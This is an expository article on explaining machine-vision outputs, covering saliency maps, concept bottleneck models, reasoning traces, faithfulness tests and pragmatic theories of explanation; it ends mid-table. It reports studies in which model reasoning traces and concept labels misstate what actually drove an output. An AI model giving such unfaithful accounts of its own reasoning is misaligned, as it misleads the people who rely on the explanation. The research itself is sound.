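# What people expect from explanations of machine vision, and when meeting those expectations conflicts with faithfulness

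## Explanations of what a machine sees, and two ways to judge them

Machine vision is the use of computers to interpret images. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn from examples how to turn pixel values into an output. An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. A vision-language model takes a picture and text, usually a question, and answers in text. Both contain millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly from them. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply that reason in a form people can use.

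An explanation of a vision model's output usually takes one of three forms. A saliency map is an overlay that marks how much each part of the image supposedly mattered to the output. A concept explanation uses nameable features, such as "striped" or "has wheels", instead of pixels to explain the output. A reasoning trace is the text, and sometimes the image crops, that a model produces before its answer.

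### How each form works

The two broad ways to make a saliency map are to look inside the network and to experiment on it as a black box.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses values from inside the network to map which parts of a picture support a label. The method suits convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each with high values wherever some pattern, such as a snout or a wheel, appears in the picture. Grad-CAM takes the score for one label, such as "tiger cat", and computes its gradient with respect to every cell, which is how much the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly. It averages the gradients across each grid to get that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, drops the negative values, which probably belong to other labels, and stretches the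 result over the picture. In the older networks that the paper used, the grids measured only 14 by 14 cells, so the map is blurry, with no clear outline. The method needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) explains a classifier's output without looking at its internals, by hiding random parts of the image and recording how the output changes. It switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off at random, enlarges and smooths the grid into a mask the size of the picture, and darkens the picture where the mask is off. It then runs the classifier on the darkened picture and records the probability of the label being explained. After 4,000 or 8,000 rounds, depending on the network, it averages the masks, weighting each by the probability recorded for it. In the resulting map, a pixel is bright if the label tended to stay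 probable while that pixel was visible. In one photograph of sheep, a standard classifier had also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep.

Grad-CAM measures how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the network, while RISE measures how hiding large pieces of the input changes the output. They can therefore give different explanations for the same picture even when both are implemented correctly.

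Concept explanations also come in two versions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extracted concepts from an already trained network. To test whether stripes matter to "zebra", an analyst runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, then fits a simple classifier that separates the two sets of internal activations. This yields a direction inside the network that represents "striped". The method then shifts the activations of each zebra photograph slightly in that direction and checks whether the zebra score rises. The result is the share of zebra photographs whose score rises. Because any set of pictures will yield some direction, the analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discards concepts whose results are unstable.

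In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built the concepts into the network from the start. Their network for grading arthritis in knee X-rays first predicts ten clinical features, such as bone spurs, and then computes the grade from those predictions alone. A radiologist who thinks a bone spur is really an artefact can change that value and see the grade change. The explanation can still be wrong about the model, however. As *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes, the concept values can carry extra information about the image, and the final stage may rely on this leakage instead of the concepts themselves.

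A reasoning trace needs no separate method, because the model writes it. A vision-language model generates text in pieces that each depend on what came before, and training can encourage it to produce some working before the answer. Recently, this working has begun to include images. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, models since withdrawn from ChatGPT, which could crop, zoom and rotate an image partway through their reasoning. According to InfoQ's *Google Supercharges Gemini 3 Flash with Agentic Vision* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash uses a similar loop of planning, running code that alters the image, and processing the result. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to attach a point or a box to the objects mentioned in its written steps. The resemblance of these traces to a person's working proves little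 about how the model reached its answer. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that in 83.7% of cases, the image-cropping model DeepEyes had settled on its answer before it received the crop.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. The paper is about language software, but the distinction applies equally well to images. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how well it matches what they would expect. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the model's output. An explanation can have one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an added component that learns from human-written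 justifications to write one for each output. The text will sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects the computation that produced the output.

Plausibility is a relation between an explanation and a person, so researchers measure it by collecting people's ratings or by comparing a map with a human rationale, the region that a person marks as the right evidence. In the pointing game, a common version of this comparison, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model. If a first-year student rather than a radiologist reads a heatmap, the map's plausibility may change but its faithfulness does not. Its faithfulness may change if researchers retrain the network and keep the old map.

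Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched how the model works would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Correct answers can't be used either, because they show what the model should have done, and an explanation must also cover the model's mistakes. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point with a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier outputs "car" because of the road, a map that highlights the road is right, but comparing it with a human's box around the car would lower its score.

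Selvaraju and colleagues judged Grad-CAM in both ways. They compared its maps for a question-answering model with records of where people had looked to answer the same questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.136, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ordering. To measure faithfulness, they covered a classifier's input one patch at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the result with the Grad-CAM map. That correlation was 0.254. The two figures aren't comparable because the models and images differed. The faithfulness correlation was higher than those of rival methods, which ranged from 0.168 to 0.220, but it is still weak.

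### An invented X-ray

In an invented example, a classifier gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.92. Someone blanks out the lung, runs the classifier again and gets 0.88. They restore the lung, blank out a small metal marker in the corner of the image, and get 0.35. The score depends much more on the marker than on the lung. The classifier has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task, perhaps because the hospital with the sickest patients used that marker.

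| What the map highlights | Probability after blanking that region (0.92 before) | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lung | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| The corner marker | 0.35 | No | Yes |
| The shoulder | 0.91 | No | No |
| The lung, for a second classifier that did learn the disease | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |

The last row needs a different classifier. No explanation method can produce a map of the original one that is both plausible and faithful, because its output depended on something that no radiologist would accept as evidence.

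A person who sees only the map cannot tell which row applies. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that a viewer who meets an unexpected map cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is flawed. The marker map at least gives the viewer a reason to check, while the lung map gives none. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that this combination, plausible but unfaithful, may be the worst. They imagine a judge who mistakes the explanation attached to a prediction of reoffending for the model's real reasoning.

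Simulatability, a third measure, involves both the person and the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they measure an explanation by how much it improves those predictions. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. If the hospital cropped the corners off its X-rays, someone who had seen the marker map would correctly expect the pneumonia score to drop, while someone who had seen the lung map would expect no change.

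The test is easy to spoil. Some explanations display the model's predicted probability, which gives the answer away, so Hase and Bansal, who worked with text and tables, explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They also had people make predictions before seeing any explanations, and they balanced the model's right and wrong outputs so that people could not do well just by guessing the true label. Papers disagree about what the test measures. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) repeats the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, while *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) treats it as a shift away from faithfulness and towards usefulness. The second view seems safer, since a person can learn to predict a model from hints that do not describe how it works. User studies are needed to find out whether explanations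 help people in practice.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Blanking regions by hand works for one X-ray, but Petsiuk and colleagues automated the process to test thousands of maps. Their deletion test ranks the pixels by the map's scores, sets the top batch to a constant value, records the label's new probability, and repeats until every pixel has been replaced. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the highest-scored pixels mattered to the prediction, the probability drops early and the area is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map produces a fast rise in probability and a large area.

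On the invented X-ray, the curve would fall to about 0.35 almost at once with the marker map, but would stay near 0.88 with the lung map until the deletions reached the corner. The gaps are smaller on ordinary photographs. With one standard network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The tests are still in regular use. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies them to a recent vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and perturbs both text and image patches.

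Their main weakness is that a program cannot delete a pixel, only replace its value, and the choice of replacement affects the result. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred canvas, because a classifier may output "balloon" when the test restores an oval patch of a picture on a plain one. For deletion they rejected blur, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *FRInGe* (2026) uses blur for both, so its deletion scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

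Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 saliency methods and over 2,000 images. Changing only the replacement pixels changed how the methods ranked. The researchers proved that the same thing happens with a simple linear model, so the complexity of neural networks is not the cause. For that model, RISE is among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the replacement is zeros, but a different group scores best when it is random noise. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images so degraded that they were unlike anything in the network's training data. The test therefore mostly measured how the network handles such images.

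None of the replacements tested avoided the problem. Those that removed information well also made the images stranger. Plain grey patches look empty to people, but networks confidently assigned labels to images that were entirely grey. Filling the gap with realistic scenery from a generative model also fails. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generator replaces the snow with more snow, so the evidence the classifier uses stays in the picture. Picard and colleagues proposed a replacement image tailored to each network, which improved the trade-off but did not remove it.

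The 0.88 for the blanked lung therefore needs careful interpretation, because it describes the classifier's response to an X-ray with a hole in it, an image unlike any a hospital would produce. Blanking one region at a time also assumes that the regions contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify as an assumption behind most tests of this kind. If the lung and the marker were each enough on their own to produce the classifier's output, blanking either one would barely change that output, and the test would wrongly indicate that neither mattered.

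The deletion and insertion tests can also contradict each other. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues compared two versions of a brain-tumour classifier in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026). The brightest point of the map fell on the tumour in 27% of cases with the first version and 36% with the second. The second version did better on insertion but worse on deletion. Each score is evidence about one way of editing images, so a result that holds under several ways of editing deserves more trust.

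Even a perfect test of faithfulness would not make a fully faithful explanation usable. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that such an explanation would be the entire description of the network, which nobody could read. Any usable explanation leaves out most of the computation, which is partly why Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Somebody has to choose what to include, and the obvious guide is what the reader hopes to find. But researchers disagree about whether plausibility is a proper goal. Then the questions are what people expect from an explanation of what a machine saw, and how much faithfulness is lost in meeting those expectations.

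## The case for ordered steps from evidence to conclusion

One view is that people expect an explanation of an image to move step by step from evidence to conclusion. Someone trying to convince a colleague of their reading of an image points to a spot, names what is there, and connects it to a conclusion. On this view, a heat map is a poor explanation even if it marks exactly the right pixels, because viewers have to connect those pixels to the conclusion themselves.

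A map marks places but can't show how they relate. *REX* (Chen and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of "the apple is above the pear" and "the pear is above the apple", which have opposite meanings but could share the same map. A map is also hard to dispute, whereas a reader can reject one step in a chain of reasoning and accept the rest. A radiologist might agree that a patch of lung looks hazy but deny that this kind of haze suggests infection.

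Steps can also make a bad reason obvious. For the classifier in the invented X-ray example, a faithful chain would go from "there is a metal marker in the corner" to "pneumonia", and any radiologist would notice that no medical finding connects the two. But this only works if the steps are the ones the model took. A system designed always to supply a finding would report an opacity in the lung, which would be more convincing than the lung heat map and just as false. The case for ordered steps therefore depends on whether people explain images in steps and whether a machine can report the steps it actually took.

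### How radiologists explain an X-ray

The most direct evidence about people comes from Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*. They wanted to know why radiologists distrust the explanations that come with diagnostic software. Their example is a chest X-ray with a Grad-CAM overlay, the label "pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) and a probability of 0.824.

They observed 7 radiologists and 6 residents, who are doctors training in the specialty, as they interpreted 12 chest X-rays and explained them to other radiology practitioners. They then transcribed the explanations and divided them by the kind of information each phrase carried. This gave seven kinds of segment, which they illustrate with a simplified explanation of their own:

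| Segment | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region of interest | Gets both people looking at the same place | "This blob" |
| Finding | Gives the feature its radiological name | "ground glass opacity", with "hazy shape" as support |
| Impression | Infers what the finding means for the patient | "an infection like COVID" |
| Next step | Puts the impression in its clinical context | "I'd order a follow-up CT" |
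| Hedge | Signals uncertainty | "might be" |
| Alternative | Raises another possible conclusion | "If it's an artifact" |
| Process | Helps the listener with the method of interpretation itself | "next I would check" |

The explanations tended to move in order from the region to the finding, then the impression, then the next step, becoming more abstract as they went. Hedges occurred at every stage, and alternatives could come at any point. The order was looser when the explainer was describing a process of discovery that had not been linear. Listeners at every level of expertise received every kind of segment, which Kaufman and Kirsh take to mean that even experts need at least some connecting information. They don't recommend giving every listener all the detail, and suggest that software could reveal it gradually.

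They argue that explanations with this structure may be more useful and trustworthy than heat maps, and would let a doctor cross-examine the system. Their study described how 13 people explained X-rays to other people, so it did not test this claim. No machine produced explanations with this structure, and the researchers did not measure whether doctors who read them made better decisions or trusted correct outputs more than incorrect ones.

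The paper also gives a reason to doubt that a machine could fill in the segments truthfully. Radiologists look for edges, blobs, contrasts and textures that they can describe in words, but a classifier responds to whatever patterns were statistically useful in training, whether or not anybody has a word for them. If no words describe the patterns it used, the "finding" segment cannot report them accurately.

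### Two strategies for the same picture

Radiologists share training and a vocabulary, so they may be unusually uniform. *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 62 people from a university, using images of everyday categories such as zebras, lemons and sofas. They first named the object in each of 160 images as fast as they could. They then saw the images again with the correct labels and typed an explanation of each label for someone who did not know the categories, such as a very young child. An eye tracker recorded where they looked and in what order, and a statistical model grouped people whose eyes moved in similar ways.

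Participants used two strategies for explaining. Explorative participants scanned the image widely and wrote more about visible features, such as black and white stripes. Focused participants kept to a smaller part of the foreground object, looked more at the text box, and used more words close in meaning to the label, as "chair" is to "sofa".

Two computer-vision specialists rated how well the explanations would teach someone new to the category, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explorative participants' explanations averaged 4.4 and focused participants' averaged 3.7. Another 124 people tried to guess the category from the text alone, and succeeded 63% of the time with focused explanations and 53% with explorative ones. The visual detail in explorative explanations seems to suit readers who don't know the category, while the conceptual hints in focused ones seem to suit readers who do. The evidence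 about teaching is weaker than the evidence about guessing because it rests on the specialists' ratings, and nobody actually learned a category from these explanations.

There is therefore no single human pattern for a machine to match. A designer who wants "human-like" explanations has to decide which humans to match and for which reader. Qi and colleagues suggest separate benchmarks for different needs. Human explanations also don't replay how the person saw the picture. People's gaze ranged more widely when they were explaining a picture than when they were recognising it, and a person's strategy in one task did not significantly predict their strategy in the other.

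Qi and colleagues also compared people's gaze with saliency maps for a standard classifier. Every map best matched the gaze of explorative participants while they were explaining. A version of RISE with a correction for uneven masks came closest, followed by ordinary RISE and then Grad-CAM. They suggest that RISE matches gaze better because it shows which visible features change the output, and people favour observable causes when explaining.

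However, much of the similarity may come from covering the object. An outline of the object drawn by a person resembled the gaze maps about as closely as ordinary RISE did and more closely than Grad-CAM did, although the corrected RISE beat the outline. The comparison also provides no evidence about order, because it pooled each group's fixations into one heat map per image, which discarded their sequence.

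People and classifiers differ most in whether they process an image in sequence. People take it in piece by piece, through a series of fixations, while a classifier can process all of it at once. If software adds a sequence to the explanation of such a classifier, the sequence is a way to present the evidence and does not describe the computation. A designer who wants the sequence to describe the computation has to change the system so that it works in steps.

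### Building the steps in

Chen and Zhao changed what the model learns to write. One of their examples is the question "Is the plate on the table both dirty and silver?", which breaks down into five operations:

1. Select the table.
2. Relate: find the plate that is on the table.
3. Verify that the plate is dirty. It is.
4. Verify that the plate is silver. It is not.
5. And: combine the two results. Both had to be true, so the answer is no.

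The questions came from GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs. Each photograph has a scene graph that lists its objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Chen and Zhao reduced GQA's 127 types of operation to 12, and wrote a program that goes through the steps of each question, looks up the results in the scene graph and fills in a sentence template. The program produced 1,040,830 explanations, in which a pointer to a region of the image replaces the name of each object.

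They then trained a model to produce both answers and explanations. It scored 68 for pointing to the right regions, compared with 31 and 34 for two earlier explanation methods trained on the same data. It also answered 66.2% of GQA's validation questions correctly, compared with 64.1% for a model trained on answers alone. The benefit was larger when answers were scarce. A model that first learned from all the explanations and then saw only 10% of the answers reached 61.9%, while one trained on that 10% without explanations reached 51.8%.

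The explanations clearly help the model learn, but this does not show that they describe how it answers. They came from the scene graphs, so they describe how the correct answer follows from the picture, regardless of what the network does. In training, the penalties for a wrong answer and a wrong explanation are separate terms in a sum, and a model can reduce both without making its answer depend on its explanation. Chen and Zhao did not test whether changing a step changed the answer. They did find that the model gave the correct answer a higher probability when its explanation contained the right colours, with a correlation of 0.74. The apple and pear example was supposed to show that steps could add relations, but for relations the correlation was only 0.18, and the explanations included just 29% of the relations they should have.

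Modular visual programs go further because their steps produce the answer. In a neural module network, each operation is a small network, with a name such as "find" or "filter", that passes its output to the next. For the plate question, one module would locate the table and pass its location to another, which would find the plate there. In later systems, such as VisProg and ViperGPT, a language model writes a program that calls existing vision tools.

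*Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 100 studies, argues that working in ordered steps is closer to human reasoning and makes errors easier to locate. The survey also describes weaknesses. If the language model plans from a text description of the image, it can't recover anything the description left out. Benchmarks rarely check the intermediate steps, so a wrong step can go unnoticed when the final answer is correct.

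Concept bottleneck models are the shortest kind of chain, with only the concepts between the image and the label. Koh and colleagues found that correcting a model's mistaken concepts substantially improved its accuracy. They also noted that this requires a real bottleneck. If the final stage also receives the image, information can bypass the corrected concepts.

### Modules that do not do what their names say

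*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) tested whether modules perform the operations they are named after. The task was to decide whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, counts them, keeps only the black ones, counts again, and compares the two numbers. The researchers supplied the correct program each time to test only its execution. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each step should select, and the researchers scored how closely the modules' selections overlapped with them, with 1 as a perfect score. The modules had to choose from boxes that an object detector proposed, which limited the best possible score to 0.89.

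The most flexible version of the network was right 71.2% of the time, almost as often as a comparable network without modules (71.7%), but its step score was 0.11. In one case the counting module correctly output three, although the "find" module before it had assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. In the dog example, the network reached the right answer even though its "find" module had missed one of the dogs. The network had merged finding and filtering into one operation.

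This happens because training rewards only the final answer. If the counting module has access to the image, it can learn to do the other modules' work itself. A word's representation can also carry information from the rest of the sentence. When asked to find llamas, one version selected none of those in the picture, presumably because its representation of "llamas" had absorbed "eating" from the same sentence, and no llama was eating.

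Subramanian and colleagues used a counter with no access to the image's visual features, hid the rest of the sentence from each module, and trained "find" and "filter" in advance on labelled objects. With these changes, the step score rose to 0.47 and accuracy fell 2.5 points to 68.7%. The gain is large relative to the loss in accuracy, but many steps still don't match their names.

The score compares each step with what a person would expect from it, so a low score may mean that a module does a different job from the one in its name, or that it does the right job badly. The "find" module averaged 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins, but the safety pins may have been too rare or too small. The llamas and the merged dog modules are better evidence that some modules are misnamed.

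In the visual experiments, faithful steps didn't help the model handle new kinds of question, and the network with the least faithful steps tended to generalise best. In the same paper's experiments on text, supervising the steps did help, raising the score on unfamiliar operations from 32.3 to 78.3. A developer of vision systems who cares only about accuracy has little reason to make each module perform the step it is named for.

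### Information hidden in concepts

Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem, called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). Here Y is the label, C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage occurs, for example, when the model's value for "striped" carries more information about the label than whether the animal is actually striped. Suppose a model outputs 0.91 for "striped" on zebras and 0.97 on tigers. A person reads both as "striped", but the final stage can use the difference to distinguish zebras from tigers.

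Researchers noticed early that concepts might not mean what their labels suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied explanation methods to the concepts and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) helps to explain how such a model can still be accurate, by showing mathematically that a long enough list of concepts will probably separate the classes even if the concepts are random. Suppose a network represents each image as d numbers, and a linear rule can separate the classes using those numbers. If random directions in that space replace the real concepts, the classes remain separable with high probability once the number of directions is on the order of d.

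One way to detect leakage is to retrain the model with the concept labels shuffled among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the images. If the model still classifies well, it can't be relying on what the concepts mean. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports no sign of leakage in its own design on this test and a related one, but strong leakage in an older design that learns without human concept labels.

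*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested models with soft concepts, which pass on graded values, and models with hard concepts, which pass on only yes or no. The table shows the percentage of images that each kind labelled correctly, alongside the result for an ordinary network.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Soft concepts | Hard concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
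| CUB (bird species) | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| PartImageNet (objects and their parts) | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |

The most revealing row is PartImageNet, whose 40 concepts are too few to tell most of its 158 classes apart. Even a classifier given the true yes-or-no value of every concept is right only about 12% of the time. The soft models' 71–75% accuracy must therefore come mostly from something other than whether the named parts are present. The usual check of concept accuracy would not reveal this, because every model predicted the concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy.

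Some of the extra information may be harmless. A graded value for "wheel" could reflect how much of the wheel is visible. But a person who reads "has wheels" as the reason for the label still doesn't see what the model used.

Hard concepts almost eliminated leakage, and on the bird dataset they did not reduce accuracy. On Pascal-Part they reduced it by at least 19 points, even though that dataset has four times as many concepts as classes, so having many concepts does not always preserve accuracy. To recover the lost accuracy, developers have tended to let more information reach the class prediction. They can represent each concept with many numbers instead of one, which tends to make leakage worse, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Or they can add a path that bypasses the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*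 notes that removing this bypass can substantially reduce accuracy.

Alshami and colleagues also tested the models on synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases, which was below chance, and detected that the old one was gone in 50–61%. The researchers think that the models had memorised the usual attributes of each species. If so, the models in effect recognise the species first and then fill in its usual features, although the explanation presents those features as the evidence for the species.

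Their evidence about location is weaker. With Grad-CAM, only about 5% of the highlighting for a concept in Pascal-Part fell on the correct part. Part of this apparent failure is due to Grad-CAM itself, because its maps are coarse and the parts are small. On the birds, a sharper variant raised the figures from 26–40% to 53–68%.

### What structured explanations cost in accuracy

Present-day vision-language models can write out concepts and rules on request, with no special architecture. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, measured what the request does to accuracy. They gave four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout) one or five labelled pictures of each of two to four classes, and asked them to classify a new picture. The pictures showed flowers, pets, textures or everyday objects. The request came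 in five versions:

- the label alone
- a short explanation in ordinary language
- a list of visible features
- features plus if-then rules for every class, and a check of which rule applied
- axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining categories

Over 2,080 runs, average accuracy fell at each stage, from 93.8% for the label alone to 90.1% for the axioms. Each version had 416 runs, so the total drop is about 15 pictures.

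Most of the drop in accuracy with axioms came from Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest model by total size, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average of the other three went from about 93.3% to 92.5%. LLaMA 4 Scout did slightly better overall with axioms, and its accuracy on textures rose from 76.4% to 86.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the four, lost 0.7 points, so the drop may be even smaller for more capable models.

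The five versions differ in how much structure they demand, but also probably in how familiar the models are with each format. Models rarely need to write description logic, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suspect a lack of training in it. Another language model, grading the explanations from 1 to 5, gave the description logic axioms 2.97 for logical coherence and every other format at least 4.72. The models seem to have struggled with the notation, which doesn't show that they struggled to reason in steps.

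The if-then rules are closer to what Kaufman and Kirsh had in mind, since they go from features through a rule to a label. They lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, compared with about 0.2 points for explanations in ordinary language. The grader rated the rules best at picking out features that separate the chosen class from the others. The experiment did not test whether any of the explanations described how the model reached its label, or whether they helped a human reader. On accuracy alone, the results give little reason to avoid asking for steps, provided that the model can write them in a familiar form.

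## The case for answering the question the person asked

On the pragmatic account, which comes from philosophy and the psychology of conversation, a good explanation answers the question that a particular person asked in a particular situation. An explanation can lead logically from evidence to conclusion and still fail to do this. Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray "pneumonia", and a doctor who expected fluid in the lungs asks why. She wants to know what evidence favoured pneumonia over fluid. Pointing out a hazy patch and concluding pneumonia doesn't answer her question, because fluid can look hazy too.

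### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. But the same words can express several questions. His example in a companion chapter, *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" This could mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the second question but not the first.

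He therefore defines a why-question as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

- P is the topic, the fact to be explained, such as "the classifier labelled this picture a wolf".
- X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic, such as the labels "wolf" and "husky".
- R is the relevance relation, which settles what kind of reason counts. "Why does the blood circulate?" could be a request for a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or for a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues).

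Someone who answers "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A" claims that P is true, that the alternatives are false, that A is true, and that A is relevant in the sense R specifies. Van Fraassen rules out an answer if accepted background knowledge implies that A is false. He judges the remaining answers by how probable A is, how strongly it favours P over the alternatives, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. In one of his examples, a university admits women at a lower rate than men because women tend to apply to its more selective departments. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate. "Janet is a woman" seems to explain why the university rejected her, but it becomes irrelevant once we know which department she applied to.

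Van Fraassen argues that context can select only among scientifically relevant factors, which keeps explanation from being a matter of taste. He borrows a case in which four experts explain one death on the road. The physician cites multiple haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defective brake, and the town planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. Their interests determine which cause each of them picks, but all four causes contributed to the death. Similarly, an explanation of a classifier's output can select only among the factors that affected it. If the score depended on a metal marker and not on the lung, a doctor's interest in lungs doesn't make the lung a cause.

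The formal definition does not include that limit, and philosophers have objected that it leaves the relevance relation, R, too open. Suppose R is "a medical finding that supports the diagnosis". A hazy lung is then a relevant and true answer to "why pneumonia?", even if the classifier ignored the lung. A designer who wants faithful explanations has to define R as "something that made a difference to the model's output". *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticises the broader view that the truth of an explanation depends on what is relevant in the context and on the contrast being drawn there. A more cautious view is that context determines which true explanations are worth giving.

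### Facts and foils

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton studied questions of the form "why this rather than that?", where "that" is the foil. In his example of a famine in India, a drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries that had a drought. Both are causes of the famine, but each explains it relative to only one of the foils.

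Lipton's condition is that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no corresponding event in the case of the foil. If two countries both had a drought, the drought can't explain why only one had a famine. This makes explaining easier, because the explanation can leave out everything the two cases share. It can also make the explanation more useful. A complete account of why a car is belching black smoke would include many things the car also needs to run normally, and an owner who removed one of them might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally leaves those things out and cites the fault.

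Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, argued that the plain and contrastive readings of a why-question should be equivalent. If that is right, a full explanation of "wolf" would also explain "not husky", since a classifier with one top label can't output both. Lipton objected that if contrasts could be explained by exclusion, the same explanation would work for every foil. Suppose a race is held at high altitude, which suits Johnson and Williams but not Christie. The altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams.

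### Explanation as conversation

In *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (1991), the psychologist Denis Hilton argues that every why-question has an implicit "rather than". People explain an event by citing the factor that separates it from the contrast case, and treat the factors both cases share as background. So nobody can judge an explanation without knowing the question it answers. Hilton also argues that an explanation given to a listener should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation, which require it to be probably true, informative, relevant and clear.

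Miller (2018) brought this work to AI in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He concluded that people's explanations are contrastive, that people select one or two causes from many, and that explaining is a social act in which people fit the explanation to what they think the listener believes.

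In one experiment he reviews, participants read about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. If they believed the partner already knew about George's character, they cited the circumstances, and vice versa. In another experiment, people predicted a student's grades from his hours of study. Irrelevant details about him made their predictions less extreme, but not when the researchers said the details had been chosen at random. People seem to assume that whatever an explainer includes must matter. Neither experiment used images, but if the same is true of pictures, a saliency map that highlights incidental areas would mislead viewers as well as distract them.

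*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) tries to derive several such features of explanation from the dynamics of conversation. Its only other assumption is that "why" and "because" communicate some relation of dependence, usually a causal one. So however well an explanation suits its listener, it is faithful only if the dependence it communicates exists.

Miller illustrates the account with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods in images. When a user asks why it labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, it replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings. When asked how it knows there are eight legs, it highlights them in the image. When asked why it did not answer "octopus", it replies that it classifies only arthropods. The program can answer truthfully because Miller imagines that it counts legs, which an ordinary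 neural network may not do.

People often leave the foil out of their question, so software has to guess it. Miller suggests using the normal case as a default, or inferring the foil from gaze or gestures. If the guess is wrong, the software gives a true answer to a question the person didn't ask. When people do state the foil, it reveals what they expected, which is why Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) describes it as a window into the questioner's mental model.

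### One photograph, two foils

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf". The picture shows a grey animal with pointed ears and a long muzzle on a snowy hillside. In the training photographs, wolves and sheep usually stood in snow and huskies usually did not. For simplicity, assume each label's score is the sum of contributions from three features.

| Feature | Wolf | Husky | Sheep | Wolf minus husky | Wolf minus sheep |
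|---|---|---|---|---|---|
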